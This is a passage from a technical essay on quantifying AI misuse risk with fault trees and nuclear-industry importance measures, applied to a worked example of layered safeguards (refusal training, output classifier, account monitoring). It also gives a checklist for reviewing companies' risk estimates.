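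In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine types of cyberattack. They asked experts for the probability that each step would succeed, given that the previous step had succeeded and that the attacker's AI had a certain score on a test of hacking ability. When either of two techniques is enough, they add the two probabilities and subtract their product, so that they don't count cases where both succeed twice. They use a separate rule when the attacker can try only one of the techniques.

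Conditioning each failure only on the one before it can capture most of the dependence. In the redesigned stack, where R, C and M must all fail, the product of P(R), P(C given R) and P(M given C) is 0.332. The true probability is 0.335, and assuming independence gives 0.252.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also propose Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, using phishing as their example. They consider fault trees useful for finding root causes but too static for AI systems that keep changing. They acknowledge that Bayesian networks need regular updates too, and that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex one.

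*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents minimal cut sets as a way to choose which routes to harm to quantify first. It warns against simply adding up individual failure probabilities, because harm often results from interactions between parts of a system. It recommends Bayesian networks and copulas for modelling those interactions.

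None of these papers calculates total risk by adding cut-set probabilities. The rare-event approximation is therefore more likely to enter an AI risk estimate through software borrowed from the nuclear industry or a hand calculation than through AI researchers' published methods.

Assuming independence without justification is a more common problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. The paper found no agreement on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or another method suits each type of AI risk. It also points out that modelling dependence gets harder as parameters are added, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five. Estimating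 all of these correlations could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good reason to keep the model small.

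## Why risk achievement worth saturates and what to rank by instead

Once a company has an accurate probability of harm, it will want to know which safeguard to work on. Nuclear analysts answer this with importance measures, which compare basic events by their effect on the top event. Risk achievement worth, one of the most widely used, is almost useless for ranking when harm is already likely, even if the analyst calculates it exactly.

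### Five measures

The measures use three versions of the top-event probability. P is the current probability, P₁ is the probability if a given basic event is certain, and P₀ is the probability if that event is impossible. An analyst can compute P₁ and P₀ from a decision diagram by setting the event to true for P₁ and to false for P₀.

- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is P₁ / P.
- Risk reduction worth (RRW) is P / P₀.
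- Fractional contribution is (P − P₀) / P, the share of the risk that disappears if the event can't happen.
- Birnbaum importance is P₁ − P₀.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by P.

For the classifier in the running example, P is 0.7511, P₁ is 0.905 and P₀ is 0.6485. Its RAW is therefore 0.905 / 0.7511 = 1.20 and its RRW is 0.7511 / 0.6485 = 1.16. The exact values for all four events are:

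| Event | RAW | RRW | Fractional contribution | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training fails | 1.10 | 15.0 | 0.933 | 0.779 | 0.983 |
| C, output classifier fails | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.137 | 0.257 | 0.479 |
| M, account monitoring fails | 1.20 | 1.92 | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.839 |
| W, unprotected copy reachable | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.017 | 0.262 | 0.067 |

RAW ranks refusal training last and the unprotected copy first. RRW and fractional contribution both rank refusal training above the unprotected copy. Perfect refusal training would cut the probability of harm from 0.751 to 0.05, while ruling out an unprotected copy would cut it only to 0.738.

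Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) introduced both worths in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They recommended RRW for choosing which improvements would reduce risk most, and RAW for choosing which equipment most needs maintenance and reliability checks. A company deciding where to improve its safeguards is making the first kind of choice. RAW is the wrong measure for that decision even when failures are rare, although its values are at least widely spread in that case.

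Names and formulas vary between authors, so a reviewer should check them before comparing results. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) defines RRW as the reciprocal of the ratio used here, which would give refusal training 0.067 instead of 15. Fractional contribution is also called criticality importance.

### Two ceilings on RAW

RAW is P₁/P, and P₁ can't exceed 1, so RAW can't exceed 1/P. In the example, this limit is 1 / 0.7511 = 1.33. W reaches it because an unprotected copy makes harm certain.

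The event's own probability p sets another ceiling. Campaigns in which the event happens and harm follows have probability p × P₁, and they are only some of the harmful campaigns, so p × P₁ is at most P. Dividing both sides by pP gives

RAW = P₁ / P ≤ 1/p

| Event | Ceiling from the event, 1/p | Ceiling from the harm, 1/P | Actual RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| C | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
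| M | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| W | 20.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The risk achievement worth (RAW) of refusal training is almost at its ceiling. Refusal training already fails in nine campaigns out of ten, so making it fail in the tenth can't add much risk. In *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, Vrbanić and Basić (2018) derive the ceiling of 1/p, where p is the component's failure probability. They likewise conclude that an unreliable component in a nuclear plant can't have a very large RAW, because the present risk estimate already includes most of its failures.

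RAW and fractional contribution are closely related. If the basic events are independent, Shannon's expansion gives

P = p × P₁ + (1 − p) × P₀

Subtracting P₀ from both sides gives P − P₀ = p(P₁ − P₀), and subtracting P from P₁ gives P₁ − P = (1 − p)(P₁ − P₀). Dividing the second result by the first shows that the increase from losing a safeguard is (1 − p)/p times the decrease from perfecting it. Dividing both changes by P then gives

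RAW = 1 + fractional contribution × (1/p − 1)

For R, the last factor is 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11, so even a fractional contribution of 0.933 adds only 0.10 to the RAW. For W, the factor is 19, so a fractional contribution of just 0.017 adds 0.33. RAW therefore gives more weight to events that seldom happen.

In principle, an analyst who knows p can recover the other measures from RAW. Vrbanić and Basić give the formula for RRW:

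RRW = (1 − p) / (1 − p × RAW)

But near the ceiling, the RRW calculated from RAW is extremely sensitive to rounding. With p = 0.9, a RAW of 1.10 gives an RRW of 10 and a RAW of 1.11 gives 100, while the correct RRW is 15. Rounding RAW to two decimal places therefore loses information the company needs about its refusal training.

### The nuclear cutoff of 2

Dividing the four failure probabilities by a hundred shows how RAW behaves under the conditions it was meant for.

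| Event | RAW, rare failures | RAW, stated values | Fractional contribution, rare failures | Fractional contribution, stated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 19.2 | 1.10 | 0.165 | 0.933 |
| C | 15.9 | 1.20 | 0.060 | 0.137 |
| M | 15.9 | 1.20 | 0.105 | 0.478 |
| W | 1,670 | 1.33 | 0.835 | 0.017 |

When failures are rare, W has the highest RAW, nearly ninety times the next highest, so the risk would increase most if W became certain. W also makes the largest fractional contribution, so both measures rank it first. With the stated values, the RAWs differ by at most 0.23.

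Nuclear operators use RAW with a cutoff. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a US industry body, drafted guidance for sorting plant equipment by its importance to safety. A component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if any of its failure modes has a RAW above 2, if the Fussell-Vesely importances of its failure modes add up to more than 0.005, or if a failure that disables it and similar components at once has a RAW above 20.

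Because of the two ceilings, an event's RAW can exceed 2 only if its own probability and the probability of harm are both below 0.5. No event in the running example can reach a RAW of 2, so an analyst who applied the RAW cutoff alone would conclude that none of the company's safeguards mattered.

All four events exceed the Fussell-Vesely cutoff, and even W, at 0.067, is more than ten times the cutoff. An analyst following NEI in full would therefore select all four, which is safer than selecting none but doesn't help the company choose among them.

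Improving a safeguard can also raise its RAW. If better refusal training lowered R from 0.9 to 0.1, the probability of harm would fall to 0.128 and R's RAW would rise from 1.10 to 6.5. The RAW would exceed the cutoff of 2 once R fell below about 0.47. A company using the cutoff to choose projects would therefore classify refusal training as important only after doing much of the work to improve it.

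Nuclear regulators have faced the reverse of this problem in very safe plants. Holtec, which is designing a small reactor, argued that the usual cutoffs would classify too much equipment as significant because RAW, a ratio, can be large even when the risk remains tiny. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* accepts higher cutoffs for this design. For single components, the RAW cutoff rises to 5 if the plant's expected frequency of core damage is between one in ten million and one in a million per year, and to 30 if the frequency is lower.

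The cutoff of 2 thus suits a particular level of baseline risk. Lowering it for AI safeguards, to 1.15 for example, would select C, M and W, but the new cutoff would be arbitrary and would have to change whenever the probability of harm did. The NRC had also approved an absolute criterion for another small reactor, NuScale, under which a component is a candidate if its failure would raise the frequency of core damage above three in a million per year. An AI company could set a similar limit on the probability of harm with one safeguard missing, though the limit would need to be above the company's present probability of 0.751.

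The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) criticised these thresholds long before the Holtec case. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), it considered the choice of thresholds somewhat arbitrary and said that their relationship to the actual risk was unknown. It preferred to judge a decision by the change in risk wherever analysts could calculate it. Analysts can nearly always calculate this change for a small tree of AI safeguards.

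### Importance measures calculated from the sum

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is harder to interpret when the analyst calculates it from the sum of the cut-set probabilities. The analyst sets one failure probability to 1, adds the cut-set probabilities again and divides the new sum by the original sum of 1.04.

| Event | RAW from the sum | Exact RAW | Birnbaum from the sum | Exact Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
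| R | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.779 |
| C | 1.52 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.257 |
| M | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.513 |
| W | 1.91 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.262 |

The value of 1.91 for W is impossible. It comes from dividing 1.99 by 1.04, which can't be probabilities because both exceed 1. The sum also gives R a Birnbaum importance of 1.10, but Birnbaum importance can't exceed 1 because it is the probability that the other events leave the outcome depending on R.

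Losing either safeguard, C or M, has exactly the same effect, because the back-up fails if either of them does. The sum also makes C appear to matter more than M, because it adds {R, C} and {R, M} separately and C's probability has further to rise, from 0.4 to 1 instead of from 0.7 to 1. For Birnbaum importance the error is reversed, and the sum gives C and M equal values when M's true value is twice C's.

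Part of the error comes from leaving redundant cut sets in the list. If C is certain, {R, C} reduces to {R}, and {R, M} is no longer minimal. Laitonen and Niemelä point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that risk programs may set a failure probability to 1 without removing such cut sets. Removing them here leaves {R} and {W}, with a sum of 0.95. But dividing this by the original sum gives a RAW of 0.95 / 1.04 = 0.91, which would mean the product becomes safer without its classifier. The ratio is meaningless because the original sum double-counts far more overlap than the new one. Capping the sums at 1 doesn't help either, because it gives W a RAW of exactly 1.

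Borgonovo describes a simpler case of the same mistake, in which a component fails if any of three things goes wrong. Setting the first probability to 1 gives a total of 1 plus the other two, and setting two of them to 1 gives a total above 2. The approximation requires small probabilities, but calculating RAW this way sets one of them to 1. A nuclear analyst can therefore get a wrong RAW from the sum even when the ordinary total is accurate.

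Rankings in a real plant model can change too. Borgonovo compares the fractional contributions of twenty events from a nuclear plant model that Epstein and Rauzy solved both exactly and with cut sets. One event ranked third in the exact calculation but sixth in the cut-set calculation, though the sum may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Uses of a low RAW

A low RAW still means that losing the safeguard would change little, given the rest of the system and the attackers in the model. Without its refusal training, the company in the example would see harm in 829 of every thousand determined campaigns instead of 751. If the company had to switch off one safeguard for a day, the exact calculation suggests that losing refusal training would add the least harm.

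This result applies only to determined attackers. Many people who ask for something harmful may give up at the first refusal, and this fault tree doesn't cover them. Switching off refusal training could give them many harmful answers, so the company would need to calculate RAW for that group separately.

Improving a safeguard with a low RAW can still achieve a lot. Refusal training has the lowest RAW because it fails so often, which is also why improving it has so much potential. Touzet and colleagues recommend what they call bottleneck analysis, which means finding the point in a chain of events where an intervention would most effectively disrupt the whole chain. In the example, that point is refusal training, even though RAW ranks it last, because perfecting it would close both routes that don't involve a stolen copy.

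A high RAW can indicate over-reliance on one safeguard. Vrbanić and Basić consider a system with a single line of defence that fails with probability 0.1. Halving that probability halves the risk but doubles the RAW, from 10 to 20. Adding a second, different defence that fails half the time also halves the risk, but leaves the first defence's RAW at 10. They prefer adding the second defence because it spreads the reliance.

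When harm is likely, RAW's ranking is easier to see if each loss is measured as a share of the campaigns that the safeguards currently stop. The company stops 0.2489 of all campaigns. Losing refusal training would lower this by 0.078, or 31%. Losing either the classifier or the monitoring would lower it by 0.154, or 62%, and an unprotected copy would reduce it to zero. The order is the same as for RAW, but the differences are much clearer than those between the RAW values of 1.10, 1.20 and 1.33.

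### Fussell-Vesely importance and fractional contribution

Fussell-Vesely importance and fractional contribution are both meant to measure how much an event contributes to the risk. The two measures are identical when an analyst adds the cut set probabilities. Making C impossible removes {R, C} from the sum, so the total falls by that cut set's probability, and both measures equal 0.36 / 1.04 = 0.346.

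Under exact calculation the two measures are very different. C's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.36 / 0.7511 = 0.479, but its fractional contribution is only 0.137. Out of a thousand campaigns, the refusal training and the classifier both fail in 360. In 257 of those, harm would have occurred even with a perfect classifier, because the monitoring also failed or the attacker had an unprotected copy. A perfect classifier would have prevented harm in the other 103. Fussell-Vesely importance counts all 360 campaigns, while fractional contribution counts only those 103.

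Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, show the same difference with a system that fails when any two of its three components, A, B and C, fail. Its minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. If all three components fail, the cut sets containing A have occurred, but repairing A would not restore the system because {B, C} has also occurred. With failure probabilities of 0.01, A's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.668 and its fractional contribution is 0.664, so the distinction hardly matters. With failure probabilities of 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.50.

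They prefer fractional contribution because it gives the actual change in risk. It is the share of the risk that would disappear if the event became impossible, and the same share would be added if the event's probability doubled. Doubling C from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the probability of harm from 0.7511 to 0.8537, an increase of 13.7%, as fractional contribution predicts. The Fussell-Vesely figure would instead imply an increase of 47.9%, to an impossible probability of 1.11.

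This discrepancy comes from the definition of Fussell-Vesely importance, so a better method of calculation can't remove it. The measure also ignores an event's effect on success branches. In the earlier event tree with two routes, improving the safeguards on route A makes the sequence "A holds, then B fails" more likely. Fractional contribution includes that change when the analyst recalculates the whole tree, but Fussell-Vesely importance doesn't, because it uses only the cut sets containing A's failure.

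Bäckström and colleagues recommend keeping the Fussell-Vesely measure mainly for comparisons with older results that used it. They say that their company's program, RiskSpectrum, will relabel fractional contribution as "FC/FV" and the old measure as "FVH", for "historical". A reviewer who sees "FV" in a table of AI safeguards should therefore ask which calculation produced it. In the example, the classifier contributes about half of the risk by one calculation and about a seventh by the other.

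The choice of measure also affects the formula linking RAW to contribution. Laitonen and Niemelä write it with Fussell-Vesely importance, which is correct for the sum. But putting the exact Fussell-Vesely value for C into the formula gives a RAW of 1.72, above the ceiling of 1.33, so an exact calculation has to use fractional contribution instead.

Fractional contributions can add up to more than 1, because a harmful campaign that either of two repairs would have prevented counts towards both safeguards. In the example they add up to 1.57.

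### Ties and groups of safeguards

Very different safeguards can have the same value on an importance measure because of the structure of the tree. *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) uses the example of a system with two parallel lines, each of which fails if its pump or its valve fails. The pumps are less reliable than the valves, but all four components have a RAW of 8.84 because losing either part of a line has the same effect, just as losing the classifier has the same effect as losing the monitoring. The Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.61 for the pumps and 0.41 for the valves.

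Ranking by fractional contribution also produces ties. Suppose the company adopted the redesigned stack, in which R, C and M must all fail for an attacker to get past the safeguards.

| Event | RAW | Fractional contribution | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.09 | 0.827 | 0.266 |
| C | 2.24 | 0.827 | 0.599 |
| M | 1.35 | 0.827 | 0.342 |

The fractional contributions are equal because perfecting any of the three safeguards would close the whole route. This doesn't help the company choose among them, since no real safeguard is perfect. RAW is more useful here than in the original design, partly because the probability of harm is lower, at 0.289. It shows that the company relies most on its classifier. Birnbaum importance gives the same order. Rausand's *Component Importance* derives the general rule that when several components must fail together, the most reliable one has the highest Birnbaum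 importance.

Ranking safeguards one at a time can also hide the value of improving two together. The ACRS warned that a group of components may be important even if none of its members is. In the original design, a perfect classifier alone would lower the probability of harm by 0.103, and perfect monitoring alone would lower it by 0.359. Perfecting both would lower it by 0.701, which is more than the sum of the separate reductions (0.462) and exactly as much as perfecting the refusal training. A company that does not know how to improve its refusal training much should therefore evaluate the two back-up safeguards as a pair.

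Fractional contribution extends easily to groups of events. The analyst sets the probability of every event in the group to zero and recalculates, which gives 0.933 for C and M together. Borgonovo explains that Birnbaum importance does not extend to groups, because it measures the effect of changing one probability while the others stay fixed.

### Removing a safeguard when failures are dependent

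If safeguards tend to fail together, "the classifier has failed" can mean either that the company switched the classifier off or that someone learned it let an answer through. The first gives the analyst no information about the request, but the second suggests that the request was easy to get past the safeguards.

In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, the probability of harm is 0.720. Switching off the classifier raises it to 0.905. Learning that the classifier failed raises it to 0.976, because the refusal training and the monitoring are then more likely to have failed too.

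The difference is larger for improvements. A perfect classifier would lower the probability of harm from 0.720 to 0.668, a fractional contribution of 0.07. But among campaigns in which the existing classifier worked, the probability of harm is only 0.549. Using that figure as P₀ would give a contribution of 0.24, more than three times the correct value. This overstates the benefit because three quarters of those campaigns involve hard requests, which the other safeguards also handle better, and installing a better classifier wouldn't make attackers choose harder requests.

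This matters when calculating importance from a simulation or from records of past campaigns. Borgonovo and Smith estimate RAW and Birnbaum importance from a single simulation by separating the trials in which a component failed from those in which it didn't. Their 50,000 trials gave a RAW of 8.88 for one pump, close to the exact 8.84, without a separate run for each component. The method works because their components fail independently. If safeguards are dependent, the analyst should rerun the simulation with the safeguard removed or made perfect and everything else unchanged. The formula linking RAW to fractional contribution also relies on independence and doesn't hold for these recalculated values.

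### Choosing a measure

For decisions about improvements, the simplest measure is the decrease in the probability of harm, P − P₀. It gives the same order as RRW and fractional contribution because P is the same for every safeguard and all three measures rise as P₀ falls. It is also easier to explain, because readers can understand "perfect monitoring would prevent 359 of every thousand campaigns from causing harm" without knowing risk analysis. For decisions about removing safeguards, P₁ − P gives the same order as RAW. Neither difference is divided by the baseline risk.

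Laitonen and Niemelä argue for absolute measures using the example of a pipeline with one pump and one valve. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe's RAW rises from 99 to 47,400, although the pipe is unchanged. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, since a broken pipe disables the system either way. Laitonen and Niemelä recommend plotting each event's failure probability against its Birnbaum importance. The product of the two is P − P₀, the event's potential for improvement, so events with the same potential lie on the same curve.

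Birnbaum importance alone is most useful for deciding which inputs to measure more carefully. An error of 0.1 in R changes the estimated probability of harm by 0.078, while the same error in C changes it by 0.026. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates and then putting most of the data-collection effort into the components with the highest Birnbaum importance. The company in the example would therefore collect data on refusal training first and monitoring second.

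Birnbaum importance ranks possible improvements as if every failure probability could fall by the same small amount. This puts W slightly ahead of C, although W's failure probability can fall by at most 0.05. Fractional contribution ranks them as if every failure probability could fall by the same percentage, which puts C well ahead. Real improvements may fit neither assumption, so a company that knows how much each project would reduce a failure probability should calculate each project's result directly.

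The table gives the question that each measure answers and the order in which it puts the events in the original design.

| Measure | Question | Order in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease in probability, P − P₀ | How many fewer campaigns would cause harm if this event never happened? | R 0.701, M 0.359, C 0.103, W 0.013 |
| Fractional contribution | What share of the present risk would disappear? | R, M, C, W |
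| RRW | By what factor would the risk fall? | R, M, C, W |
| Increase in probability, P₁ − P | How many more campaigns would cause harm if this event always happened? | W 0.249, C and M 0.154, R 0.078 |
| RAW | By what factor would the risk rise? | W, C and M tied, R |
| Birnbaum importance | How much does the result change for a given change in this input? | R, M, W, C |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | In what share of harmful campaigns does a cut set containing this event occur? | R, M, C, W |

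## Deciding whether an overestimate matters

Defenders of the simple sum usually argue that it errs on the safe side. A company that acts on too low an estimate may release a product that helps people cause harm, whereas one that acts on too high an estimate only spends more on safeguards than it needed to. A reviewer can also check the sum by hand.

### The case for the simple sum

The sum works best when the only question is whether a design meets a limit. Suppose a company requires the probability of harm per determined campaign to be below 0.35, and is considering the redesigned stack, in which an attacker without an unprotected copy has to defeat all three safeguards. The sum for that design is 0.302. If the inputs are right and the failures are independent, the true probability can't be higher, so the design passes. Using the exact figure of 0.289 would not change the decision.

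Guidance for US nuclear plants accepts this kind of reasoning. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) says that an analyst doesn't need a realistic model if a conservative one shows that an uncertainty doesn't threaten the limit. One of its tests is to assume that a failure will happen when its probability is uncertain. In the company's original design, assuming that the refusal training will fail raises the exact probability of harm only from 0.751 to 0.829. If the limit were 0.85, the company wouldn't need to settle whether R is 0.8 or 0.95.

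Precision may also seem unimportant when harm is very likely. Bäckström and colleagues (2026) write that a strong earthquake may lead to core damage with probability 0.8 or higher, and that a slight loss of precision is then "not necessarily a major concern". Similarly, a company that would refuse to release a product if the probability of harm were 0.75 would also refuse if it were 1.

The inputs are uncertain too. An overshoot of 38% looks small beside the sixfold difference between the guard model's two measured failure rates.

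### Limits of the defence

Uncertain inputs are a good reason to report a range of results, but not to add a known error to every result, especially when a few lines of code would remove it.

The remark about earthquakes depends on how rare they are. A plant's yearly risk from strong earthquakes is their frequency multiplied by the probability of damage when one happens. As Bäckström and colleagues explain, the strongest earthquakes shouldn't normally dominate the total, so an error in their damage probability has little effect on it. They still consider it desirable to show that this probability is below 1. But for an AI company, determined campaigns may be common. If there are a thousand a year, a failure probability of 0.75 rather than 1 means that the safeguards stop about 250 of them.

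Double counting makes the sum err on the safe side, but other errors can make it too low. With the easy and hard requests described earlier, the redesigned stack has a probability of harm of 0.368, above the limit of 0.35. The company would have approved it because the sum was only 0.302. The sum was too low because it used a product of failure probabilities that was too low. Drouin and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic part of a conservative analysis can partly cancel the conservatism of the rest. They reserve "bounding" for an analysis that covers the worst credible outcome and also puts an upper limit on its likelihood.

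A design can be safe even if its sum is above the limit. With a limit of 0.8, the original design would fail on its sum of 1.04 but pass on its exact value of 0.751. A sum below the limit shows that a design passes, but if the sum is above the limit, the analyst has to calculate more accurately before anyone rejects the design.

### Choosing between improvements

Suppose the company can afford one project, and each project would lower one failure probability by 0.2. The table shows how much each project would reduce the probability of harm according to the three calculations.

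| Project | Reduction in the sum | Reduction in the min-cut upper bound | Exact reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: C from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| Monitoring: M from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| Refusal training: R from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.124 | 0.156 |

Improving the monitoring prevents harm in twice as many campaigns as improving the classifier, but either improvement lowers the sum by the same amount. The better classifier lowers it by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the share of campaigns in which the refusal training fails and the classifier now works when it would previously have failed. But the monitoring fails in 70% of those campaigns, so harm occurs anyway. That leaves 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054, or 0.051 after excluding campaigns in which the attacker has an unprotected copy. The corresponding figure for better monitoring is 0.18 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.103, which is higher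 because the classifier works 60% of the time and the monitoring only 30%.

Overestimating the risk therefore also overestimates the benefit of a safeguard. A company that relied on the sum would expect the classifier project to prevent harm in 180 of every thousand campaigns, but the project would prevent harm in only 51. If the monitoring project cost one and a half times as much as the classifier project, the company would conclude that the classifier was better value, even though monitoring would prevent more harm for the money.

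The sum can fall when the probability of harm rises. Suppose the company pays for a better classifier by cutting its monitoring staff, so that C falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and M rises from 0.7 to 0.85. The sum falls from 1.04 to 0.995, which looks like a small improvement, but the exact probability of harm rises from 0.751 to 0.802. Each sum is a valid upper bound for its own design, but the difference between them doesn't bound the change in risk, so an analyst who overestimates the risk both times could still approve a change that makes the product more dangerous.

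### Conservative assumptions in nuclear studies

Conservative assumptions cause the same problem in nuclear risk analysis, where they distort comparisons even if the arithmetic is exact. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) considers a system with two independent barriers, each with a best-estimate failure probability of 0.001. Removing one for maintenance makes the system a thousand times as likely to fail. If a cautious analyst enters 0.01 for each barrier, removing one appears to make failure only a hundred times as likely. If one barrier is out of service for twelve hours a year, those hours account for 58% of the year's risk under the best estimate but 12% under the cautious one.

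The same thing happens in the running example. If the classifier's true failure probability is 0.2 but the analyst enters 0.4 to be safe, switching the classifier off appears to raise the probability of harm by 0.154, when the real increase would be 0.205.

Conservatism can distort a comparison because it may not affect every option equally. In *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, Saunders and Burns (2014) tested how conservative assumptions affected fire studies of three US nuclear plants. Assuming that operators and fire brigades can stop a fire from growing reduced the estimated frequency of core damage from fires by 64% at one plant, but by only 1% and 4% at the other two. They conclude that more realistic studies would probably change the main findings and could greatly affect which plant changes get priority. Saunders and Burns are consultants to an industry that would benefit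 from lower estimates, but the uneven effect is a problem for anyone comparing plants.

The NRC's policy, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), also asks for evaluations that support regulatory decisions to be "as realistic as practicable". Drouin and colleagues explain that a conservative assumption in one part of a model can hide the significance of another, particularly when analysts use the model for ranking.

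### Capping the sum at 1

Capping makes every design with a sum above 1 look equally bad, so it can hide improvements much larger than the small classifier change in the running example. Suppose the company with ten language classifiers improves its refusal training so that R falls from 0.9 to 0.5, again leaving M and W aside.

| | R = 0.9 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| Capped sum | 1 | 1 |
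| Exact probability of harm | 0.895 | 0.497 |

The improvement would prevent harm in about four of every ten campaigns, but the capped sum stays the same. A manager who saw only the capped figures might cancel the project. They might also approve removing a safeguard, since the capped figure can't rise any further.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can find most of these problems with seven checks. The order matters because even an exact calculation is useless if its inputs refer to different things.

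1. Find the unit of each probability. Every figure should refer to a campaign by the same kind of attacker with the same number of attempts. A report fails this check if it mixes shares of prompts, requests and accounts, or gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.
2. List the basic events with probabilities above 0.01, and mark those above 0.1. The first group calls for caution if many cut sets share events, and the second calls for it even if only a few do. A report that gives a total without a table of inputs fails. The reviewer should also ask where round numbers came from. Nusbaumer warns that nuclear analysts often enter a value like 0.9 to disable part of a model, and that some models contain values such as 24 or 365 as numerical workarounds.
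3. Look for sums above 1. The report may print one openly, but it may also round it down to 1 or multiply it by the number of campaigns. If a company expects 20 determined campaigns a year and predicts 20.8 harmful ones, it has used a sum of 1.04.
4. Compare the sum, the min-cut upper bound and the exact value. A report fails if it gives one figure and doesn't name the method. Agreement between the sum and the bound isn't enough, because both can be a third too high when the event that the cut sets share is rare.
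5. Check the success branches. If the sequence "A holds, then B fails" has the same probability as B failing alone, the analyst has probably left out the probability that A holds.
6. Ask how the analyst treated dependence. A report fails if it doesn't mention the subject, or if it describes the safeguards as independent layers without evidence from testing them together.
7. Recompute the ranking of safeguards or projects from exact values. Warning signs include a ranking that doesn't name its measure and equal credit for safeguards with very different failure rates. The ACRS recommended that panels classifying nuclear equipment should see the results of alternative approaches and sensitivity analyses, and a reviewer can ask for the same.

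How much checking is needed depends on the decision. Drouin and colleagues expect more justification as a result gets closer to the limit, and generally accept a qualitative argument about uncertainty when the result is well below it. A reviewer could skip the fourth check if the sum is far below the limit and nobody is using the report to choose between projects. The checks on units and dependence are still necessary, because the sum does not protect against those errors.

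### A flawed write-up

Suppose a reviewer receives this invented summary of the running example:

> Refusal training failed in 90% of our tests, the output classifier in 40% and account monitoring in 70%. There is a 5% chance that an unprotected copy is reachable. The total risk is 1.04, so we conservatively treat harm as certain. In one campaign in twenty, the refusal training will hold but the attacker will use an unprotected copy. Different teams built the three safeguards, so their failures are independent. Cutting the failure rate of either the classifier or the monitoring by 20 points would lower the risk by 18 points. We recommend the classifier project because it is cheaper.

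It's unclear from the first sentence what a test was. If it was a single prompt, the refusal training would almost certainly fail at least once in a campaign of 60 attempts, and 0.9 would be too low. The reviewer has to ask the company what it meant before going further. Suppose the company replies that all the figures refer to campaigns of up to 60 attempts by a determined attacker.

All four probabilities are above 0.01, three are above 0.1, and R is in two of the three cut sets, so the sum is likely to be much too high. It comes to 1.04, which confirms the overestimate because a probability can't exceed 1. The reviewer calculated a min-cut upper bound of 0.775 and an exact value of 0.751. Harm is therefore far from certain, since the safeguards stop about a quarter of campaigns.

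The "one campaign in twenty" is the probability of W. The refusal training holds in a tenth of campaigns, so the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one campaign in two hundred.

Separate teams are weak evidence of independence, since a request that looks innocent may get past safeguards that different people built. If the reviewer assumes nothing about dependence, the same four inputs are compatible with any probability of harm from 0.60 to 0.95. The reviewer should ask the company to run staged campaigns against the whole product.

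The 18 points come from the sum. If the failures are independent, the classifier project would lower the risk by about 5 points and the monitoring project by about 10. The classifier project could be the better purchase only if it costs less than half as much as the monitoring project.

### What a report should disclose

A reader needs to know the method of calculation, the unit, the bounds on the result and the assumption about dependence. For the running example, a short statement can cover all four:

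> The probability of harm is 0.75 per determined campaign, which is up to 60 attempts by an attacker with public tools and no specialist skill. We calculated it exactly with a binary decision diagram. For independent failures, simpler methods give values between 0.750 and 0.775. We have not tested whether the safeguards fail together. If they do not fail independently, the probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95 with the same inputs.

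The report should also list the basic events and cut sets with their probabilities, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation. Drouin and colleagues similarly ask nuclear operators to give results for each contributor to the risk as well as the total.

Companies disclose this much only if they choose to. In their paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call on developers to assess serious risks but largely leave the methods undefined. Two companies with equally safe products could therefore report different figures, such as 0.75 from a decision diagram and 1 from a capped sum.

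Some details, such as which safeguard fails most often against which technique, could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure. A company could publish the short statement and give the full tree and test results only to an independent reviewer.
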